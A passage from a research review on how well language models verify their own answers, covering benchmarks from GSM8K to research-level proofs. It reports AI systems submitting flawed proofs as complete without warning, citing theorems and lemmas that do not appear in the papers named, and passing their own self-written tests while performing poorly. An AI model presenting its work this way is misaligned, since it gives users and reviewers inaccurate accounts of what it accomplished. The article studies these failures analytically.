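| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 10.0% | 1.23 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.7% | 1.21 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.3% | 1.20 |

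In Qwen-2, the relative gap rises from 10.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 14.3% for the 72-billion-parameter model, but this rise could come from how the gap is calculated rather than from better checking. The implied ratio falls slightly over the same range. If the larger model had told its right answers from its wrong ones as well as the smaller one did, its relative gap would have been about 16%.

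Higher accuracy alone cannot explain the growth of the relative gap in Llama-2. If the ratio had stayed at 1.03, the 70-billion-parameter model would have had a relative gap of under 2% instead of 12.2%. In Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, higher accuracy accounts for about half of the gap's rise from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models therefore seem to separate their right and wrong answers better, but much less than the relative gap suggests, and in some families the improvement stops early as model size increases.

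These ratios are rough. When a model always answers a question correctly, the relative gap is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and this happens most often with the strongest models. Leaving those questions out or counting their gaps as zero would make the strongest models look worse at checking in the table than they are.

The ratios are also small. Even for Llama-2 70B, passing the check raised the odds that an answer was right by only 29%. Song and colleagues found that the most common grade was 10 out of 10 for every model whose grades they plotted, so keeping only answers graded 8 or higher removed few wrong ones.

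*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on pairwise comparisons of answers, in areas such as fiction where no answer key exists, and then compared each trained model with its original version. The trained version won 54.6% of the comparisons with the original at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. A model that learned nothing would win about half of them at any size, so higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the increase. But larger models may simply learn more from the same quality of feedback.

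### Better checkers, subtler mistakes

When a model checks its own work, making it larger changes both the solver and the verifier. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models judge answers from other models in the same family. The gap between solving and checking grew with the size of the verifier when the solver was fixed, but shrank as the solver got larger when the verifier was fixed. The researchers attribute the shrinking to larger solvers making errors that are harder to detect.

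Arithmetic could also explain part of the second effect, because a solver that is usually right leaves less room for improvement. But if a verifier accepts fixed shares of right and wrong answers, the absolute gap grows with the solver's accuracy until the solver is right somewhat less than half the time. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K only rises from 12% to 48%, so arithmetic alone should have given larger Llama-2 solvers larger gaps with the same verifier. Their gaps were smaller, which supports the researchers' explanation, as does Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more wrong answers from stronger solvers.

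The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was probably a better checker than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it also had subtler errors to find. The nearly constant ratio in the larger models therefore doesn't mean that their ability to check stayed the same.

### Sudoku and trivia

On Sudoku, checking improves by more than accuracy can explain. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 small puzzles, in which every row, column and quadrant of a 4-by-4 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Most models solved fewer than 3% of them and gained nothing from checking. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers added 17 points, nearly tripling its accuracy.

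To produce a gain of that size at such a low pass rate, the check must have raised the odds that an answer was right by a factor of at least 3.6. With a factor of 1.2, roughly what Qwen-2 72B achieved on GSM8K, the gain would have been less than 2 points. This is one of the few results in which a model that usually fails a task still checks its own answers usefully.

But size alone did not determine whether checking helped. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B solved almost the same share of the puzzles, 1.6% and 1.7%, yet checking added 5.5 points for Llama-3.1 and took away 0.8 for Llama-3. The difference must come from how they checked or from which puzzles they could solve. At these pass rates, a handful of puzzles may decide the result. Llama-3's relative gap was −36%, and a loss of 0.8 points can produce a gap that large only if the filter removed correct answers to a few puzzles that the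 model nearly always solved.

Song and colleagues' explanation is that checking a Sudoku is easy but still requires some reasoning, and that the smaller models had probably seen many examples of checking mathematics in training but few of checking Sudoku. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also describes such a threshold. Small models often rejected their own correct solutions or "corrected" them into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback. The paper also notes that other studies have improved models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters using the models' own feedback, so the threshold depends on the task and the model family.

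On trivia, model size made no difference to the gap between solving and checking. Song and colleagues used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Accuracy rose from about 7% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41% for the largest, but the gap always stayed below one percentage point. The researchers conclude that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it.

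This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma, where keeping only the trivia answers that the model accepted would have raised accuracy from 75.5% to about 82%. But Gemma gave one answer per question, so its check could help by rejecting answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly. Rejecting those answers doesn't help in Song and colleagues' study, which compared answers to the same question. For trivia, that study also used only one-word verdicts, the least stable of its methods.

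*The Future of Facts* found a larger gap between producing and checking facts in the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 than in the full-size ones. It defines the gap as accuracy at checking minus accuracy at answering, so the gap can grow just because a model recalls fewer answers. The smaller versions were also worse at checking, especially at rejecting false statements, so their wider gap reflects an even larger drop in answering accuracy.

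### Models that check as they solve

Lu and colleagues compared 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. Their main analysis covers 21 models with post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The researchers did not train any of the models specifically to check answers.

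Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Self-verification produced smaller gains than verification within or across families, and its gains did not grow as models became better solvers. These gains were close to zero for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, the most capable families in the study.

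The researchers present this as an apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, but the two studies report different measures. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew, while the absolute gap showed no trend. Verifier gain is also an absolute measure, so finding that it does not grow with solving ability is consistent with that result. The studies actually differ in that the newest models gained almost nothing.

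Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve, so another check would catch few remaining errors. To test this, they searched the solvers' outputs for 17 phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from checking themselves.

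The phrases show that the models write as if they were checking, but they don't show that the models catch errors. Longer outputs are more likely to contain the word "wait", and Qwen3 and DeepSeek differ from the other families in many ways besides using these phrases.

Another result suggests that checking while solving is not the whole explanation. Post-training made both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves. But Qwen2.5 hardly ever uses the checking phrases even after post-training, so something else must have reduced its gain.

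One possible explanation is that more accurate solvers have less room to improve. Post-training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 solvers by 8.2% on average and that of Qwen3 solvers by 35.4%. If the verifier in the first section's worked example stayed the same, raising the solver's accuracy from 40% to 75% would cut the gain from 27 points to 15. Having less room to improve would explain a smaller gain but not a higher false acceptance rate.

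The false acceptance rate may have risen because better solvers make subtler errors, or because models prefer familiar reasoning, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

Qwen3 can solve problems with its long reasoning switched on or off, so an experiment with it could separate these explanations. A researcher could collect answers from both modes, have the same verifier judge them, and compare problems with similar pass rates. If checking while solving removes the errors that a later check would catch, the verifier should accept a larger share of the wrong answers written with long reasoning than of those written without it.

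A verifier from another model family could then judge the same answers. If the long reasoning has already removed the easy errors, the remaining errors should also be harder for this verifier to reject. If Qwen3 is instead biased towards its own way of reasoning, the outside verifier should catch errors that Qwen3 misses.

Even if Lu and colleagues are right, their explanation applies only to a check that sees one answer and has no tools. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways a separate check by the same model can still help. The verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, which a solver working on a single attempt cannot do, however often it rechecks its work. The verifier can also look up a source for a particular claim or follow a checklist of past mistakes.

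In *SIEVE*, Kim found that simple self-checks also failed to help more recent models. Six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, checked their own answers to GSM8K questions, and none became more accurate. These models probably solve most GSM8K questions already, so the result shows little about how well they would check answers to problems they find hard.

### Eighty-six competition problems

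Jain tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, smaller models from OpenAI and Google, on 86 problems from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can grade. Each model produced eight answers to every problem and then picked one. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight answers was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), but it picked a correct answer on only 36 (41.9%). Jain calls this difference the self-verification cliff and reports that it was larger for the stronger solver.

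The cliff measures what checking misses and Song and colleagues' gap measures what it adds, so both can be large at once. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its "headroom", the distance between choosing at random and always choosing a correct answer when there is one. A random choice would therefore have been right on about 35% of the problems, and the model's own judgement added about 7 points to that and missed another 13.

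The cliff can also widen while selection improves. For example, a model that recovers 36% of 20 points of headroom misses about 13 points, while one that recovers 43% of 30 points misses about 17. The second model has a wider cliff, although it is better at finding its correct answers. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. If it was the stronger solver, the stronger model missed more correct answers but recovered a larger share of what was available. If GPT-5.4-mini was the stronger one, it missed more correct answers and also recovered a smaller share.

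Two models cannot establish a trend in either case. One of them would have the wider cliff even if capability had no effect, and they come from different companies with different training methods. The sample is also small, so GPT-5.4-mini's cliff of 12.8 points, which amounts to 11 problems, has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The same caution applies to Jain's comparison of outside verifiers. Compared with self-selection, a stronger verifier from another model family raised the share of correct picks by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). These results agree with Song and colleagues' finding that stronger verifiers help more, but they add little support for it. The evidence is better for the observation that these models often have a correct answer among their samples and fail to choose it.

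### One set of attempts, three trends

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, late 2026) has enough data to apply all these measures to the same models. It compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, to GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights. The tasks required a model to use the command line, for example to configure a system or repair a program. Each model made 32 attempts at every task.

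The researchers compared the three models as verifiers by having each score the same attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and choose the one it judged most likely to have succeeded. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, a random choice succeeded 42.0% of the time and a perfect choice would have succeeded 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B closed 28% of the gap between those two rates, Tmax-9B 31% and GLM-5.2 53%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, they closed 41%, 45% and 65% of the gap, respectively. As in Song and colleagues' study, the stronger model was the better judge of a fixed set of answers.

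GLM-5.2 kept its lead as a verifier when the attempts came from stronger solvers. On attempts by Tmax-9B and by GLM-5.2 itself, across both benchmarks, it recovered 52 to 74% of the headroom, compared with 22 to 47% for the smaller models. Combining these shares with each model's success rates shows how self-verification changes between Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 on TBLite:

| Measure, each model choosing among its own attempts | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 |
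|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a random choice | 42.0% | 72.8% |
| Success rate of a perfect choice | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Points added by checking | 12 | 10 to 14 |
| Points added as a share of the room for improvement | 21% | 37 to 52% |
| Points missed | 31 | 5 to 9 |

Checking adds about the same number of points for both models, as in Song and colleagues' absolute gap. As a share of the room for improvement, it adds about twice as much for GLM-5.2. This share resembles their relative gap, although the table's figure is calculated from averages rather than task by task. The cliff, as Jain defines it, is much narrower for the stronger model, which is the opposite of Jain's result. On these three measures of the same attempts, checking either stays level or improves as capability grows.

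GLM-5.2's cliff is narrower partly because it recovered a larger share of its headroom, and partly because it started with less headroom, since its initial success rate was higher. If it had recovered only 28% of its headroom, as Qwen3.5-9B did, it would have missed 14 points, still less than half as many as the smaller model did.

These tasks may also be easier to verify than mathematics problems. The record of an attempt includes error messages and test results, so a verifier can often see evidence of failure without working out the solution. A strong model may be better at reading such evidence, which could explain why GLM-5.2 benefited from checking itself while the reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' study did not.

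The two smaller models are the same size. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. That training raised the success rate on TBLite from 42% to 55%, but when both models judged the same attempts, Tmax-9B recovered only three percentage points more of the headroom. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, also found that training a model to solve a task better did not improve its self-verification to match. Training can thus make a model more capable while hardly affecting how well it checks, which may be one reason studies of different model families disagree.

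Stronger models also don't always write better checks when they choose what to test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), models wrote programs to play video games and the tests they used to improve those programs. In all 35 combinations of model and game with valid test results, the final program scored at least 0.70 on its own tests, yet 15 of these programs played worse than the random baseline. The tests misled weak and strong models in different ways. Some models never found a program that worked, while others found one but lost it through later edits because their tests had come to rely on the same mistaken assumptions as the new program.

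### The problems that remain unsolved

Most of these studies average over problems that a model sometimes solves, and the trend may differ for problems it never solves. In one of Suvarna and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts at a task. It judged 31 of the attempts successful, and the one it chose was no more likely to be right than a random one. GLM-5.2 picked out the successful attempt every time, but the task was easy for that model, which succeeded in 29 of its own 32 attempts. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times, so there was no correct attempt to find, and the study reports no verification result.

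Leaving out such tasks makes sense when measuring how well a model selects among its attempts, but it removes the cases where the verifier should reject every attempt. The relative gap and the cliff don't measure performance on these cases either, because both are zero on them whatever the verifier does.

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on 51 AIME problems that it had failed in all 1,024 attempts at each. Its pass rate on any one of them is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.3%. The model met none of the criteria that the researchers had set before the experiment for showing that it could recognise valid reasoning better than it could produce it.

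Results from one model with 1.5 billion parameters cannot show whether larger models are better at checking answers to problems they never solve. Testing larger models on the same 51 problems wouldn't answer this either, because they can presumably solve some of them. Each model would need its own set of problems that it fails to solve in a large number of attempts, and the sets for stronger models would be harder. The most informative comparison would be how often each model accepts its own wrong answers and how often it accepts correct solutions from another source. The second measurement is needed because a model could do well on the first by rejecting everything.

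## How well do models judge their own proofs of research-level mathematics?

AI systems often present flawed proofs of research-level mathematics as complete, and models that review these proofs miss many of the errors that experts find. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, did better on a set of ten unpublished problems. It gave no answer to four, and most of the experts consulted accepted its answers to the other six. But in a later test of four systems, only about half of the proofs that the systems submitted without reservation passed review.

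Research-level problems lie near or beyond the limit of what the systems can solve, and experts grade the proofs. Developers seldom publish a system's verdicts on its own drafts, so the best substitute is what it finally submitted. A proof submitted as complete can count as accepted by the system, and a missing answer or an admitted gap as rejected. This measure is rough because a system may also fail to answer when it runs out of time.

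### Ten unpublished problems

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten problems from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online, and they kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. The answers are proofs, so a verifier usually has no short final answer to compare with its own.

While choosing the problems, the organisers tried about 20 candidates on the best public models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They gave the models a single attempt and report only that the models struggled with many of the problems.

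Companies then tried the problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five of the ten, based on expert review. OpenAI first believed another of the model's answers was correct, but later withdrew it. Because this was the company's belief, it doesn't show what the model would have concluded about its own proof.

Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. It answered six of ten problems, and a majority of experts accepted each answer, though they were not unanimous on one. Six is a small sample, and a system whose answers are right only 61% of the time would still get all six right about one time in twenty. Giving no answer to the other four problems was the best possible outcome if Aletheia could not solve them, but its verifier may have rejected correct drafts rather than wrong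 ones.

Counting successes by problem also leaves out at least one invalid proof. Aletheia wrote two solutions to problem 7, which concerns lattices in Lie groups (discrete groups of symmetries). *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes solution 7A as invalid and 7B as valid. The first of 7A's two arguments has a fatal error that is hard to spot, and the second argument depends on the first. Problem 7 counts among the six successes, but a user who received only 7A would not have had a correct proof.

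Other models also struggle to reject Solution 7A for the right reason. GPT-5.4 struggled to give a precise refutation because counterexamples to the false step are scarce online and the model had not learned any. It could more easily object to an unstated assumption that specialists in this area make by convention but that does not hold in general. A verifier that made this objection would reject an invalid proof without finding the real error. The researchers therefore added the assumption to 7A and removed the second argument before testing whether their verifier could find that error.

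### Seven hundred open problems

Aletheia also attempted 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and, according to Liu, solved four of them autonomously. When correct answers are this rare, most accepted answers are likely to be wrong, as in the first section's worked example. If Aletheia gave one answer to each problem and only those four were correct, its verifier would have had to reject more than 99% of the wrong answers for at least half of the accepted ones to be right.

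Experts also had to decide what counted as a solution. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study separates contributions that involve existing literature from other kinds of progress. This matters because some Erdős problems listed as open have known solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved one in January 2026 that turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A verifier that reads only the proof cannot detect that the problem was already solved.

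### Thirty-nine submissions

The second batch of First Proof problems provides the clearest evidence, because the organisers ran every system themselves and had experts grade every proof. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems in May and June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Each system had up to 24 hours.

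Two or three specialists refereed each submission without knowing which system had written it. The editors then graded it as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and the first two grades were passes. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without further review.

Of the 39 submissions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. The table also counts the failed submissions that the model itself described as partial solutions, according to the editors' summaries.

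| System | Main model | Submissions | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Failures described as partial | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 to 4 | $1,014 |

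Of the 22 submissions that failed, the models clearly described four as partial. Two more, both from Momus, are ambiguous. In one, the model first said the solution was only partial but then continued as if it were complete, and the other contained signs that the model had noticed an error. Depending on how those two are counted, 16 to 18 of the failed submissions had no warning. If submitting a proof without a warning counts as accepting it, the systems accepted 73 to 82% of their wrong proofs, and about half of the proofs they accepted were correct.

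These figures describe final submissions. A harness may have discarded many bad drafts before submitting one, so the figures probably overstate how often the internal checks accept a wrong draft. The organisers also required a document for every problem, which encouraged models to submit answers. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof, and ChatGPT did not admit a gap in any of its five failed submissions. It might have admitted gaps more often if the prompt had asked it to report failures.

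Technical faults also affected the results. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service returned errors, so the missing answer is not evidence about the system's judgement. The Momus team reported that timeouts corrupted some of its runs. The program coordinating the calls also inserted disclaimers into the output, so some of the admissions in Momus's submissions may have come from that program instead of the model.

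The problems were hard for these systems, but some were solvable. Before the test, the contributors tried each of the ten problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not been able to test in advance, then solved five from a single prompt. Because each system made only one submission per problem, we can't tell whether a system that failed a problem would always fail it or would solve it, for example, 40% of the time.

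Using more computation did not reliably increase the number of correct proofs. Moonshot cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and produced passing proofs for the same number of problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT, did at least as well on all nine problems it answered, and produced passing proofs for two that ChatGPT failed. A harness both writes more drafts and checks them more, so its results don't show how much of any improvement comes from checking and how much from trying again.

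### Where the failed proofs broke down

The referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. The systems sometimes asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result.

Problem 3 shows how this happens. It involves a set of coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

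Simple examples rule out nearly all values above 1/3:

- Suppose *p* is between 1/2 and 1, and there are two coins of weight 1/2. Both must land heads, which has probability *p*², and that is less than *p*.
- Suppose *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, and there are three coins of weight 1/3. At least two must land heads, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 0.4 this is 0.352, and it is below *p* throughout the range.

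The hard part is the range from 0 to 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem proved the inequality for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for fractions such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 and for a second family that appears to be new. It also gave counterexamples above 1/3. The referees asked for minor revisions. Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both claimed to prove the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3, and the referees rejected both proofs.

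The two rejected proofs relied on very similar pairs of lemmas. One lemma compared weighted coins with equally weighted ones, and the other estimated a probability for equally weighted coins. Both systems attributed these lemmas to published work that does not appear to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to Moonshot's comparison lemma. They also noted that a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's comparison lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture.

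Moonshot cost $637 to run on this problem and ChatGPT cost $16, but both used GPT-5.5 Pro and made the same kind of mistake. If a harness uses the same model to write and check a draft, a false theorem that seemed familiar to the solver will probably seem familiar to the verifier too. ProofCouncil also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, but it sometimes called Gemini and Claude models. That may have helped it avoid the false lemmas, although one problem is too little evidence to tell.

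On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It presented the theorem as a numbered proposition from a real paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. Every step after the citation was trivial, so a verifier that trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong.

ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was subtler. It correctly identified the key point of the proof, then misquoted a published result to support it. The result holds "almost everywhere", meaning that it can fail on a negligible set, but ChatGPT stated that it held everywhere. The editors remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. A verifier would have to check ChatGPT's statement against the source.

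The harnesses tried to check their citations, but the referees still flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. In at least 12, a citation was wrong, did not support the claim or referred to something that did not exist. These problems did not always invalidate the proof. The organisers had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible solution for poor citations, and several passing submissions borrowed heavily from earlier papers without crediting them.

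Some submissions failed because they addressed the wrong claim. Moonshot proved a weaker theorem on problem 4 and did not answer the question on problem 10. Momus tried to prove false statements on problems 1 and 8. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, but a proof of a weaker theorem can be correct, so a verifier will reject it only by comparing what it proves with what the problem asked.

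### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Liu reports that they cover 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release.

If each family answers roughly one problem, OpenAI published a result for about one problem in eleven. That would be a high rate of declining to answer, but it would be evidence about self-verification only if the selection came from the model's own checks. It could also have come from formal proof checking by computer or from OpenAI's staff.

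Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts. The true share with errors is probably higher, since specialists can't referee that many research manuscripts in a few days.

Closer checks of a few proofs found many more mistakes. OSVerify, a proof-checking system that Liu presents as his group's work, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal model had overlooked. The main conclusions held up after revision, so some of the preprints might have passed with minor revisions under First Proof's standards.

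The eleven preprints were not a random sample, so their error rate may not apply to the rest of the release. They do show that a model can approve a proof that contains real mistakes, even when the theorem turns out to be true. Such mistakes may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but they matter more to someone who wants to reuse the argument.

### Models as referees

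A model's verdicts can be measured directly on a fixed set of refereed proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built such a set, FirstProofGradingBench, from the second batch of First Proof. They excluded one system because its proofs contained too many errors, and kept only submissions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, of which 3 are correct and 13 contain a total of 24 distinct errors.

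The discarded system was presumably Momus, because the other three systems had exactly 13 failed submissions between them. Those three rely mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 as the verifier, so the test comes close to self-verification.

GPT-5.5 read each proof at high reasoning effort and could search the web, though not the sites where the referee reports appeared. It had to state what was wrong as well as where. It found 54% of the errors the referees identified, and about a quarter of its objections matched none of them. Repeating the check several times hardly increased the number of errors it found. Rewriting the proofs into self-contained pieces before checking them raised the share of errors found to 66%.

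A model's false acceptance rate can't be calculated from the share of errors it finds. GPT-5.5 missed about 11 of the 24 errors. It might still have found an error in all 13 flawed proofs, if the ones it missed were in proofs with several errors each. But if each missed error was the only one in its proof, the model found no real errors in about 11 of the 13. The set also has only three correct proofs, too few to estimate reliably how often the model rejects correct work.

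Liu provides a more direct comparison using a larger set of 94 proofs of First Proof problems from both batches. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, choosing a fairly weak model to imitate a verifier facing problems too hard for it to handle reliably. They asked what share of flawed proofs it would accept if it could wrongly reject no more than 5% of correct ones. The table compares the results on First Proof with those on two sets of competition proofs, one from the Putnam, a university contest, and the other from Pandit and colleagues' *Hard2Verify*.

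| Proofs | Flawed | Correct | Flawed proofs accepted, one judgement | Flawed proofs accepted, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 58 | 50 | 100% | 62% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 163 | 37 | 46% | 31% |
| First Proof | 59 | 35 | 100% | 64% |

A figure of 100% means that the model wrongly rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so the only way to meet the limit was to ignore its verdicts and accept every proof, including any flawed ones it had rejected. With 35 correct proofs, the limit allows one wrongful rejection, and a second raises the figure to 100%. The results from 16 votes are less sensitive to this, because the researchers could vary the number of votes needed to reject a proof.

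Even with 16 votes, the model accepted nearly two thirds of the flawed research proofs. But the false acceptance rate does not rise steadily with difficulty across the three sets. The rate for the Putnam, whose problems undergraduates can solve in a few hours, is almost the same as for First Proof. The sets also differ in which systems wrote the proofs and how subtle the errors are, so comparing them does not show the effect of difficulty alone.

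*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates. It used proofs from a public contest with research-level problems in number theory, and most of the participants had used AI to write them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna graded 137 proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and the researchers compared these grades with those of human experts.

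In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model graded a proof as correct when the experts had not. The published figures also allow an estimate of the false acceptance rate, the share of flawed proofs that the models graded as correct. The experts used three grades, and the most common one covered 54 of the 137 proofs (39.4%). Since no grade covered more than 54 proofs, between 29 and 54 were correct and between 83 and 108 were flawed. The models therefore accepted roughly 9 to 12% of the flawed proofs.

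Having three grades probably helped, because a model that was unsure about a proof could call it partial instead of rejecting it. The models were more lenient than the experts in 20.0% of verdicts and stricter in 13.9%, so only some of the lenient verdicts were false acceptances. The labels were not fully independent of AI, because the human graders used summaries written by models and had an AI coding agent help with some of the checking.

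Olympiad proofs are easier than research-level proofs, but they come with detailed marking schemes. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each chosen to lose a certain number of marks. This produced 48 solutions with expert marks from 0 to 7.

Agreement was measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a disagreement of *d* marks as *d*². Two experts marking the same solutions reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 when they had a reference solution and the marking scheme. A model checking its own work has neither, and under that condition the best model reached only 0.53.

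The study reports marks rather than verdicts, so it gives no direct false acceptance rate. A model that awards 4 marks to a solution worth 2 is too generous, but it hasn't accepted the solution as correct. Leniency was still common. When given the reference solution and the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro awarded 1.35 marks too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi-K2.5 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash awarded 0.69 too few.

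Whether a verifier is too generous or too strict can also depend on whether it has reference material. In a separate test on solutions with machine-generated errors, Qwen3.5-27B, marking without extended reasoning, was 1.54 marks too generous with the reference material and 3.40 marks too strict without it. This strictness resembles that of Zhou and colleagues' verifiers, which rejected correct answers they could not reproduce. Leniency with a marking scheme therefore doesn't show that a model will be lenient about its own work, where no marking scheme exists.

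### Verdicts from inside the systems

Very few developers have published what their systems concluded about their own research proofs. Liu describes one case in which the internal check apparently worked. Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes proofs and another checks them, made three attempts at a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. The checking agent rejected all three drafts, so the system gave no answer. The logs show that the system had confused closely related concepts, which suggests that the rejections were justified.

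Danus, a larger system from the same group, solved that problem after about five days. Its agents proved thousands of small facts, and a verifier had to approve each one before other agents could use it. The final proof depended on 499 of them. If 0.5% of the approved facts were wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 499 were right would be only about 8%. A 90% chance would require an error rate of about 0.02%. The real requirement is probably less strict, because an error in a minor fact may be repairable. Still, a false acceptance rate that is tolerable for a single answer can make a long proof unreliable, and Liu lists occasional false acceptances among the limitations of Danus.

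Two other cases show recent models repeatedly approving flawed proofs. Liu and two colleagues used AI to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof.

If each round had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 cases. The chance per round would have to be only about 6% for twelve misses in a row to be as likely as not. Either the error was very hard for all three models to see, or they tended to overlook the same things. In both cases, the later rounds added little to the first.

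In the second case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two mathematical constructions coincide, and Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. This is close to self-verification because the solver and the reviewers were all OpenAI systems. But Liu chose these examples to illustrate what OSVerify can do, so they can't show how often repeated reviews fail.

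The logs of all four systems in First Proof's second batch, published with the proofs and referee reports, may provide better evidence. Where a harness recorded its checks, a researcher could extract every verdict and compare the system's approval rates for drafts that ended in a pass and drafts that ended in a failure. Experts would have to grade the rejected drafts to find out whether the checks had also discarded correct proofs.

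Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third batch for August to October 2026, using a process similar to the second. A test of this kind could easily also require each system to state the probability that its proof is correct. Referees already judge the proofs, so a few dozen submissions would be enough for a first direct comparison of stated confidence with expert judgement.

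## Can training or extra computation make self-checks reliable on harder problems?

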